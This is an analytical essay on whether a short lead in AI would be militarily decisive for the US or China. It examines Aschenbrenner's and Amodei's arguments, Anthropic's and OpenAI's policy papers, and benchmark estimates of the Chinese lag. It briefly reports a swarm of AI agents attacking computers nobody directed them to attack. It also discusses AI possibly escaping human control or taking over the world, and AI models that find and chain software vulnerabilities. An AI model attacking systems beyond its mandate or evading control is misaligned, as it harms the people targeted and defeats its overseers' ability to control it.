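# Would a months-long AI lead be militarily decisive? The argument from accelerated weapons research

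## What is the argument, and what would have to be true?

Some writers on AI and some heads of AI companies argue that the first country to automate research could turn a small lead in AI into overwhelming military superiority. They reason that AI systems able to do the work of scientists and engineers would speed up weapons research many times over, so a country that had them slightly before its rival would soon have weapons the rival could not match for decades. The two countries are nearly always the United States and China. Proponents differ over how small the initial lead could be, with some suggesting two or three years and others only months.

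The idea has gained some political support in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that recommendation and President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as evidence that many Americans believe a race has already begun. Rendall et al. think racing would be a grave mistake, partly because they take seriously the possibility that somebody could win.

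### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems improve their successors. The statistician I. J. Good raised this possibility in 1965.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. Whether a lead is long or short depends on how long takeoff lasts. A country six months behind goes through most of a three-year takeoff alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes before that country begins.

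The argument's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of "technological and other advantages" that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain such an advantage. Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, that his answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. The historical leads he looked at ran from a few months to a few years. The claim that a lead of months could be decisive comes from the further point that, if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts only slightly late may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

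According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's preceding chapter, he thought a fast or medium takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. The blogger pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the large language models companies now build need long training runs, so their takeoff would take months to years rather than the hours to weeks earlier theorists imagined. Several projects could then take off at about the same time, making a decisive advantage for any one of them less likely.

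Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in a contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread, he argued, and a small group with a better method still tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea that one company could take over the world, but a weaker one when applied to a superpower, which starts with an army and a large share of the world's output. Christiano also allowed that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

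The meaning of "decisive" has drifted since 2014. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the winner to be able to neutralise any adversary quickly while losing little or nothing itself. Pimpale adds that the holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Under this definition, a weapon that would kill nearly all of humanity gives a democracy no decisive advantage, even if it would give one to a terrorist group. The EA Forum's entry on the term notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

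Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats the phrases that advocates of racing prefer, such as "robust military superiority", as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems hasty, because a country can be sure of beating one rival's army and still be far from ruling the world. The best-known historical comparison in this debate concerns such a limited victory.

### Aschenbrenner's case

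The comparison comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) did as much as any document to spread the idea of an AI race. The military argument, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", depends on an earlier chapter about automating AI research, "From AGI to Superintelligence".

He starts by arguing that AI research is unusually easy to automate. Researchers read papers, think of experiments, write code and interpret results, all at a computer, so AI systems could do the job without robots or physical laboratories. The tens of millions of AI chips he expected by 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour (a token is a word or piece of a word). If a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour, that equals the output of roughly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments leaves about 100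 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred people who work on such problems at a leading AI laboratory.

A million times more researchers would not make research a million times faster, because experiments need computing power and the automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck and estimates a speed-up of about ten times, or a decade of progress in algorithms within a year. He argues only that this number is plausible, on the ground that very able researchers already get ten times as much out of the same computing power as others do.

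The resulting superintelligences would then work on everything else. He expects them to solve robotics, perhaps after a few years' delay, and to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Robot factories would also multiply production, giving the leader more weapons as well as better ones.

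He illustrates the value of such an edge with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could give an equally decisive advantage, which he expects to hold even against a nuclear-armed rival.

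### Years, and then months

The claim so far is about a lead of years. Aschenbrenner separately writes that if "there is a rapid intelligence explosion", it is plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

The mechanism changes here along with the length of the lead. In the Gulf War comparison, the leader wins because it has spent years inventing and building better weapons. A few months leaves little time for that, so he suggests that "perhaps" the first superintelligences would be enough by themselves, before anyone has deployed them widely, for example by hacking an opponent's armed forces until they stop working. His earlier chapter similarly says that early superintelligence without robots "might be enough".

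He also sets a condition that his forecast meets only at the fast end of its range. He expects the step from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take a year, or at most a few years, "but perhaps even just a few months". If it takes a year or more, a rival a few months behind would be partway through its own intelligence explosion before the leader had finished.

Aschenbrenner describes that situation himself when he discusses safety. He compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead and finds the shorter one frightening. In the two-month case, America and China would both be developing extraordinary new weapons, deterrence would break down repeatedly, and even if America inched ahead, its victory would probably be pyrrhic. That does not sound like a decisive advantage. The two passages can be reconciled, since two months is less than six and his claim about months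 assumes a very fast explosion. Still, anyone who cites him for the view that a few months would be decisive should cite this passage too.

Much of his policy nevertheless depends on the weaker claim. He argues that AI arms control would be unstable because a country that secretly broke a treaty could gain a huge edge from a crash programme lasting months. He keeps the condition in a footnote ("If mere months of lead..."), but in the main text he describes both governments realising that a country months behind could be behind for good.

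### The arithmetic

A simple formula makes it possible to compare the two claims. Let L be the lead, meaning the calendar time by which one side reaches a given AI capability before the other. Let s be the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster a field advances than it did before automation. The technology gap G is the lead measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the speed-up is constant,

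G = s × L

This is because the follower makes the same progress L years later. By the time it reaches a given point, the leader has made another s × L years' worth of progress.

A century of military progress in less than a decade means that s is at least about 10. At a speed-up of 10, a lead of two to three years yields 20 to 30 years of technology. That matches the edge Aschenbrenner credits to the Gulf War coalition, so his figures for the longer lead are consistent. The one-year end of his range is less secure, since it yields only ten years of technology. A six-month lead yields five.

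| Lead (L) | Gap at s = 10 | Speed-up for a 20-year gap | Speed-up for a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | about 7 | 10 |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 | 15 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 | 30 |
| 6 months | 5 years | 40 | 60 |
| 2 months | under 2 years | 120 | 180 |

Weapons research would therefore have to run 40 to 60 times faster than it does now for a six-month lead to reproduce the Gulf War edge. At 40 times the speed, research that now takes a century would take two and a half years.

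In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar calculation five years before Aschenbrenner. He argued that on several occasions in the past three centuries, the strongest country of the time could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years would therefore be enough. He also imagined a leading project whose lead had shrunk to six months, which he valued at 15 to 150 years of technology. That implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, higher than his original range. At 10 times the speed, the bottom of that original range, six months is worth five years, as it is on Aschenbrenner's figures. Kokotajlo called the piece an argument by analogy and said he was not very confident in it.

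A speed-up of ten has some expert support. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown, and who do not rule out much more. They also report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are opinions about technology in general, from people who mostly do not build weapons, and they provide little support for a speed-up of 40 or 60.

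The formula is crude, and some of its simplifications favour the leader. It treats the follower as L years behind in weapons from the outset. If the two armed forces start level, the follower's ordinary progress during the lead must be subtracted, which makes the gap (s − 1) × L, or 18 years instead of 20 in the two-year case. The gap also reaches its full size only at the end of the lead. Six months into a two-year lead, the leader is only about five years ahead, so it cannot have the Gulf War edge early. Finally, G measures what researchers know how to build, and trained units get those weapons later.

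Treating the speed-up s as constant is another simplification, and it works against the leader. In an intelligence explosion s would presumably rise, and G would then depend on its average over the period of the lead. If s climbed steadily from 10 to 90 during six months, the average would be 50 and the gap 25 years. Someone who claims that a lead of months would be decisive can therefore accept a speed-up of ten at the start, provided that research in the physical world keeps accelerating at that rate.

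Aschenbrenner does not take this way out. His argument for a lead of months skips weapons research, so the speed-up that matters is the one in AI research, which he also assumes is about tenfold. A six-month lead is then worth five years of progress in algorithms. He puts the trend at half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold gain (a full order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Five years therefore makes algorithms about 300 times more efficient, a gain of two and a half orders of magnitude. He estimates that twice as many orders of magnitude separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, OpenAI models that he likens to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. The six-month leader would thus have roughly half such a jump over its rival. Multiplying s by L cannot show whether half a jump, starting from AI that already matches expert researchers, would be enough to switch off a modern military.

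Even a tenfold speed-up in AI research is contested. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give about a 60 percent chance that improvements in AI software will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about a 20 percent chance that they will compress more than ten. Their measure is stricter than Aschenbrenner's because it counts total progress, including the part that came from more computing power. He attributes at least half of past progress to algorithms, so his decade of algorithmic progress could be as little as five years of total progress.

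### Five assumptions

A short lead is decisive only if several separate things go right for the leader. Amadori and colleagues divide the argument into three steps: automated research makes the lead in AI insurmountable, the leader converts it into weapons, and the weapons neutralise opponents. Mateusz separates the claims that a decisive AI is possible at all, that America could build one soon enough in present conditions, and that America should try even if rivals respond. Together, these divisions leave five assumptions to test. Aschenbrenner's own text contains reasons to doubt most of them.

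The lead, L, has to exist and last. Aschenbrenner thinks America is ahead but expects China to steal the key algorithms or the finished models unless the laboratories improve their security. Stealing an automated researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, which could erase a months-long lead almost immediately.

The argument requires automated research to widen the lead. Amadori and colleagues report a strong form of this belief, that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow. If the speed-up is constant, G grows only until the follower has automated its research too, then stays constant. To pull further ahead, the leader needs continued acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone will establish a large enough lead.

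For the argument to work, faster research has to produce new weapons while the lead still holds. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows where the limits of science lie, and that "many frictions" could delay progress. He replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a great deal. That is reasonable if the lead lasts several years. But procurement, testing and factory construction take time, and a one-year delay would use up half of a two-year lead and all of a six-month one. The version of the argument that claims a lead of months is enough avoids this problem only by not relying on new weapons.

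The edge also has to be decisive against the actual opponent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If that is right and robotics keeps advancing slowly, AI could bring outright victory only by undermining the rival's nuclear deterrent, which the coalition did not have to do against Iraq in 1991.

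Finally, the rival would have to let the leader gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner does not expect this, because he foresees "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and thinks each side will want to disable the other's computing clusters before the advantage becomes permanent. His remedy is a lead of about two years, which would give America time to offer China a deal before China attacks. A lead of months would leave very little time to make the offer.

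## How far do the leaders of AI laboratories go?

People who run AI companies have more to lose than Aschenbrenner did from an embarrassing prediction, and more to gain from policies that hold back Chinese competitors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made very strong claims about AI and military power. But when he and his company give a figure for the lead, they say one to three years. Researchers at OpenAI treat the idea of a decisive advantage as an open question.

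### Amodei's essays

Amodei's military claims depend on his definition of "powerful AI", which he gave in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do, and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Such an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can do anything a person could do through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI has no body but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment, and he grants that the slowness of the physical world may hold it back.

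In the January essay he imagines such a country appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who think ten times as fast as everyone else. If it chose to, he writes, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by force or by influence. He argues for this briefly. He thinks the best objection is that the geniuses have no bodies, and he replies that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build their own robots. He also asks whether a dictator or a company controlling the country could gain "decisive or dominant power". He warns readers that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

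This thought experiment is of little use for judging a lead, because it includes only one country of geniuses. A rival six months behind would have its own six months later. The argument about a short lead depends on how much the first could do in those six months.

Amodei comes closer to that question in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He expects AI to become "the dominant source of military and economic power" if anything like the country of geniuses arrives. He suggests that a government with 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million each to weapons research, drone manufacture, military strategy and intelligence. He writes that a nation that faced such a power with no AI of its own, or with AI three years behind, could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

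That is a much bigger gap than the one Aschenbrenner took from the Gulf War. If the Middle Ages ended around 1500, the comparison spans about 450 years of military technology, so weapons research would have to run about 150 times faster than before automation to open the gap in three years. A tenfold speed-up would open a gap of 30 years, so the Marines of 1945 would face an army of 1915, with machine guns and heavy artillery. Even at a hundredfold speed-up, the top of the range Amodei gives for how fast AI could think, the gap would be 300 years and the enemy would have muskets.

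Perhaps this reads a simile too literally. Amodei also applies it to a nation with no powerful AI, which it fits better, and ten million geniuses improving drone production would presumably increase the number of drones as well as their quality. But the size of the technological gap that the simile implies matters for the claim about months. At a speed-up of 150, a six-month lead would equal 75 years of technological progress, and a two-month lead would equal 25. Taking the swordsmen literally therefore implies that a lead of months could be decisive. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion, and the June essay contains no estimate of how much faster weapons research would go.

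His policy is also milder than his imagery. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" any repressive regimes that stay outside. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, calls this Cold War logic, which seems fair. Containment is a plan for living beside a dangerous rival for a long time, and a government would have little need for it if it expected to disarm that rival within a few years.

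In September 2026 Amodei wrote about China again. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly argues that AI companies should limit how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In its passage on China, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes in full, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He writes that Chinese projects, if they keep control of their AI, "will be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He now uses "will be" where he used "could be" in June, and he no longer mentions the three years or says how long the Chinese lead would have to be.

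### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two possible states of the competition between America and China in 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. It estimates that America now leads by "at least several months", but calls such estimates uncertain. Anthropic thinks America may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones). These measures would also hamper Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

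Anthropic argues most carefully for the claim that America can stay ahead in AI itself. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and this cycle speeds up as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also reports that executives at Chinese laboratories say the shortage of chips is holding them back.

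Anthropic spends two sentences on the step from better AI to better weapons. It writes that advanced models will shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, and that a lead in AI will therefore bring "a widening lead across the full national security technology stack". It doesn't hedge this claim or put a figure on the widening. The company's argument about chips offers one way to defend the word "widening". A large and lasting advantage in computing power could let the leader keep researching faster even after the follower has automated its own research, so the gap would keep growing. But this would have to hold for weapons research, which also depends on test ranges and factories, and Anthropic argues it only for AI research.

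Anthropic is bolder about speed. It writes that when a new model brings a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years". All three examples are largely software. Anthropic offers little evidence that armed forces can absorb even software that quickly, beyond the fact that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek's models for drone swarms and hacking.

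Anthropic's best example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to "further penetrate critical American infrastructure". This example does specify how a short lead could do damage. But the damage Anthropic claims is more and better hacking, which falls far short of defeat. The result Anthropic measured also favours the defence, because Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

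Anthropic also objects to calling the competition a race, because the word gives "the false impression that there is a finish line" after which one side has conclusively won. It expects the contest to continue, which counts against the idea that a lead of months would be decisive. This expectation is in tension with Anthropic's talk of locking in a lead, and it is even harder to reconcile with Bostrom's notion of a decisive strategic advantage, which would be such a finish line.

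The other passage describes the worse of the two scenarios, in which Chinese models in 2028 are "only a few months behind" American ones. America therefore has the kind of lead that some writers think could be decisive, yet Anthropic calls the two sides neck and neck and writes that democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI". This is because China puts its slightly weaker models to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic says that quicker adoption could outweigh a deficit in the models. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, similarly argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to military data and command systems.

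These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Anthropic wrote them to win support for export controls, so it had a motive to make the bad one look bad. Even so, a company that believed a lead of a few months could be militarily decisive would not have described such a lead as worthless.

It also doesn't claim much for the longer lead. In the better scenario, a lead of 12 to 24 months gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI and deter aggression, as well as leverage over Beijing in negotiations about AI and trade. If AI sped up weapons research tenfold, even a 24-month lead would only just match the low end of the Gulf War edge. Deterrence and bargaining seem about the right things to expect from such a lead, and both assume that the rival is still dangerous.

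### OpenAI's open question

In February 2026 four authors at OpenAI published a much more cautious paper, *AI and International Security*. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security and listed technical questions that AI laboratories should help to answer, including when and how AI will speed up militarily important science and whether computing power will become a decisive resource. They note that the answers bear on "the possibility of decisive advantage", but don't say how likely such an advantage is.

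They do take it seriously. They ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. America is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value depends on being hard to find. Before the last of them first deploys, detection science would be fifty years ahead of where it would have been, without the speed-up, when that submarine was due to retire. This account of how research could upset a military balance is more precise than anything in Amodei's September passage, because it names the technology, the speed-up and the weapon at risk. But it unfolds over about a decade, and the speed-up is an assumption.

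Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI then ask whether the supposition is true. They quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who hopes to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also cite the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would keep those theories in use. Pruet and colleagues lean towards the view that AI will speed science up, and think the case for it gets stronger with each day's results. But they add that there are very few measurements and "no sound ability to project into the future".

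They are equally noncommittal about small leads. They cite *Situational Awareness* as a source of the idea and connect it to the possibility that AI abilities improve in abrupt jumps, but leave open whether such jumps will happen. Many of their interviewees thought adoption would decide the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot assimilate AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

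A research paper is more tentative than an essay meant to move Congress, and four employees do not speak for their chief executive. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) writes that Altman named two great risks: that humans lose control of AI, and that one person or company gains too much power. The second worry partly resembles Bostrom's, but it concerns who holds power, not how far ahead a country would need to be. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported the proposal, though supporting a slowdown does not commit Altman, Hassabis or Musk to a view about decisive leads.

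| Text | Lead in view | How it brings power | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | One AI "country" in a world that has no other | Weapons, hacking, influence, manufacturing | "A fairly good shot", if it chose to try |
| Pruet and colleagues, February 2026 | "Small leads", an idea taken from other writers | Faster military science, more computing power, better planning | Unresolved |
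| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months; a few months counts as neck and neck | Chips bring better AI, which speeds up other research; software reaches the field in weeks | "Will" widen the lead, but no finish line |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 3 years, or no AI at all | Millions of AI workers on weapons, drones, strategy and intelligence | "Could be" like Marines against swordsmen |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A Chinese lead of unstated length | AI-driven drones, as one example | China "will be in a position" to dominate, if it controls its AI |

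### From a better model to domination

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, responded to Amodei's September essay within days. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He writes that the argument would be called "an incomplete link chain" in competitive debating, because Amodei doesn't explain how a Chinese lead in AI could result in China dominating democracies.

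Bauschard first asks what kind of lead it is. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more of its factories and vehicles. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard is concerned with differences in ability that change what one side can do to the other. He tests whether such a difference exists outside a benchmark, survives the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and lasts beyond the next release. Drones also need minerals, components, energy, factories and trained units, which a higher benchmark score does not provide.

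Amodei and the others could offer a better reply than the September passage does. Bauschard's example of a serious strategic advantage is a system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American defences can neither detect nor counter. Mythos Preview is a step towards such a system, so the cyber part of the chain is no longer hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues partly answer the question of what the lead is in. They observe that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together, and infer that if this continues, whoever reaches one threshold first will be first to reach many. A lead in general-purpose AI would then be a lead in several areas at once. As for factories, Amodei would presumably say that the ten million geniuses working on drone manufacture would deal with that problem.

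The reply helps, but the chain of reasoning still has gaps. The cyber example shows a new ability, but not that the victim's countermeasures would fail. The point about thresholds concerns what models can do on a computer. Ten million brilliant advisers could probably make drone factories more productive, but somebody still has to build the factories, and Amodei doesn't estimate how long that would take. The charge that the argument ignores everything except models is unfair to Anthropic, which also discusses adoption, global sales and political stability. Yet this defence supports most of Bauschard's case, because a lead in models is not decisive by itself if adoption can cancel it out.

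Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. Amodei has a good answer, because he writes that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control, and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". His claim about domination therefore covers only the case in which control succeeds. His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks is harder to defend. Earlier in the essay, he describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, and admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

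### Does a slowdown fit with the belief that months decide?

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He also says America can slow down without giving up its lead. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, objects that he is asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

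The two requests are consistent if the lead is treated as time available for slowing down. According to Bauschard, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, which would allow a delay of about half a year, well short of a year or two. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain through chip controls would cover the remainder almost exactly. A slowdown in China could also cover it. Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

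Someone who thought that a six-month lead meant victory would be reluctant to use it up on safety work, since that would forfeit victory, and a miscalculation of a few months would let China win. Amodei's willingness to use up the lead suggests that he regards rough equality as survivable, at least for a while, and that what he fears is falling well behind.

Others who think America can safely slow down rely even less on the value of a few months' lead. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying methods that American ones have already proven and by learning from their models. Without that help, it says, they would be 13 to 14 months behind, so a slower leader would slow its follower too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that the lead of a few months was never America's real advantage. He calls it "functionally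 illusory" as long as China can catch up overnight by stealing or copying. He thinks the real advantage is that America has about nine times China's computing power for AI, which would let it give up part of its lead and still match or outpace Chinese research afterwards.

Someone could, however, believe that a lead of months would be decisive and want a slowdown for that reason. The claim about months assumes a rapid intelligence explosion, and Amodei wants to prevent one. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and he has proposed a "speed limit" on that process. A speed limit is also among the principles for legislation in his follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It would hold down the research speed-up s, which makes each month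 of lead worth less. A six-month lead is worth 15 years of progress if s is 30, but a year and a half if s is 3.

The speed limit would work only if it also bound China. If only America obeyed it, China could go through an intelligence explosion alone, and a lead of months would matter after all. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped the number of nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express article points out that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

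## How long is the American lead, and can it be kept?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimate depends a good deal on which models the testers compare and which tests they use, and new American chip controls may have begun to widen the gap since November.

### Measuring the gap

The usual method is to take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well, and count the months between their release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, did this in April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to compare students. Each AI model has an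 ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 scored roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older, on a scale that measures both the ability of AI models and the difficulty of questions. A model has an even chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, even though CAISI belongs to one side of the competition, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. One of CAISI's tests, PortBench, measures whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI built it and keeps it private, so developers cannot train for it. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent on PortBench, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.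 CAISI found a smaller gap on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the scores were 90 and 96 percent.

The next Chinese model CAISI assessed, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was closer to the American models. Z.ai released it in June, and in July CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as an American model from December and about as good at hacking as one from February. It therefore lagged by about six months overall and four in hacking.

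The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested how well GLM-5.2 can hack, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the model matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind, although a long attack is closer to what an armed force would want. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

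AISI was comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, as the research group Epoch AI often does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for hacking alone in October 2026. The leading open models are Chinese, so these figures are a fair guide to the national gap, but they leave out any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps closed. When Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as 14.

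| Tester | Models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

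### Why four months may be more than four months

Epoch AI's May figure shows that the estimated length of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI reports the same gap as four months and as eight points on its index of general ability. It compares those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points represent about seven months of progress.

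The two readings differ because the four months measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's score. If the leader has advanced quickly since then, the follower has further to go than the lag suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides a good example, using an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, a level an American model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60.

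The lead L that matters for the military argument is the time China will need to reach what America has now, and nobody can observe that until China gets there. If progress comes in jumps, a follower can look four months behind just before a jump and turn out to be much further behind after it. AISI warns that its figure cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

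The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and how the model compares with the best American ones depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one popular leaderboard. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, found that it did much worse. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In AISI's simulated attack, it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Still, it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which only a handful of American models had done before. By mid-September,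 according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as newer American models appeared.

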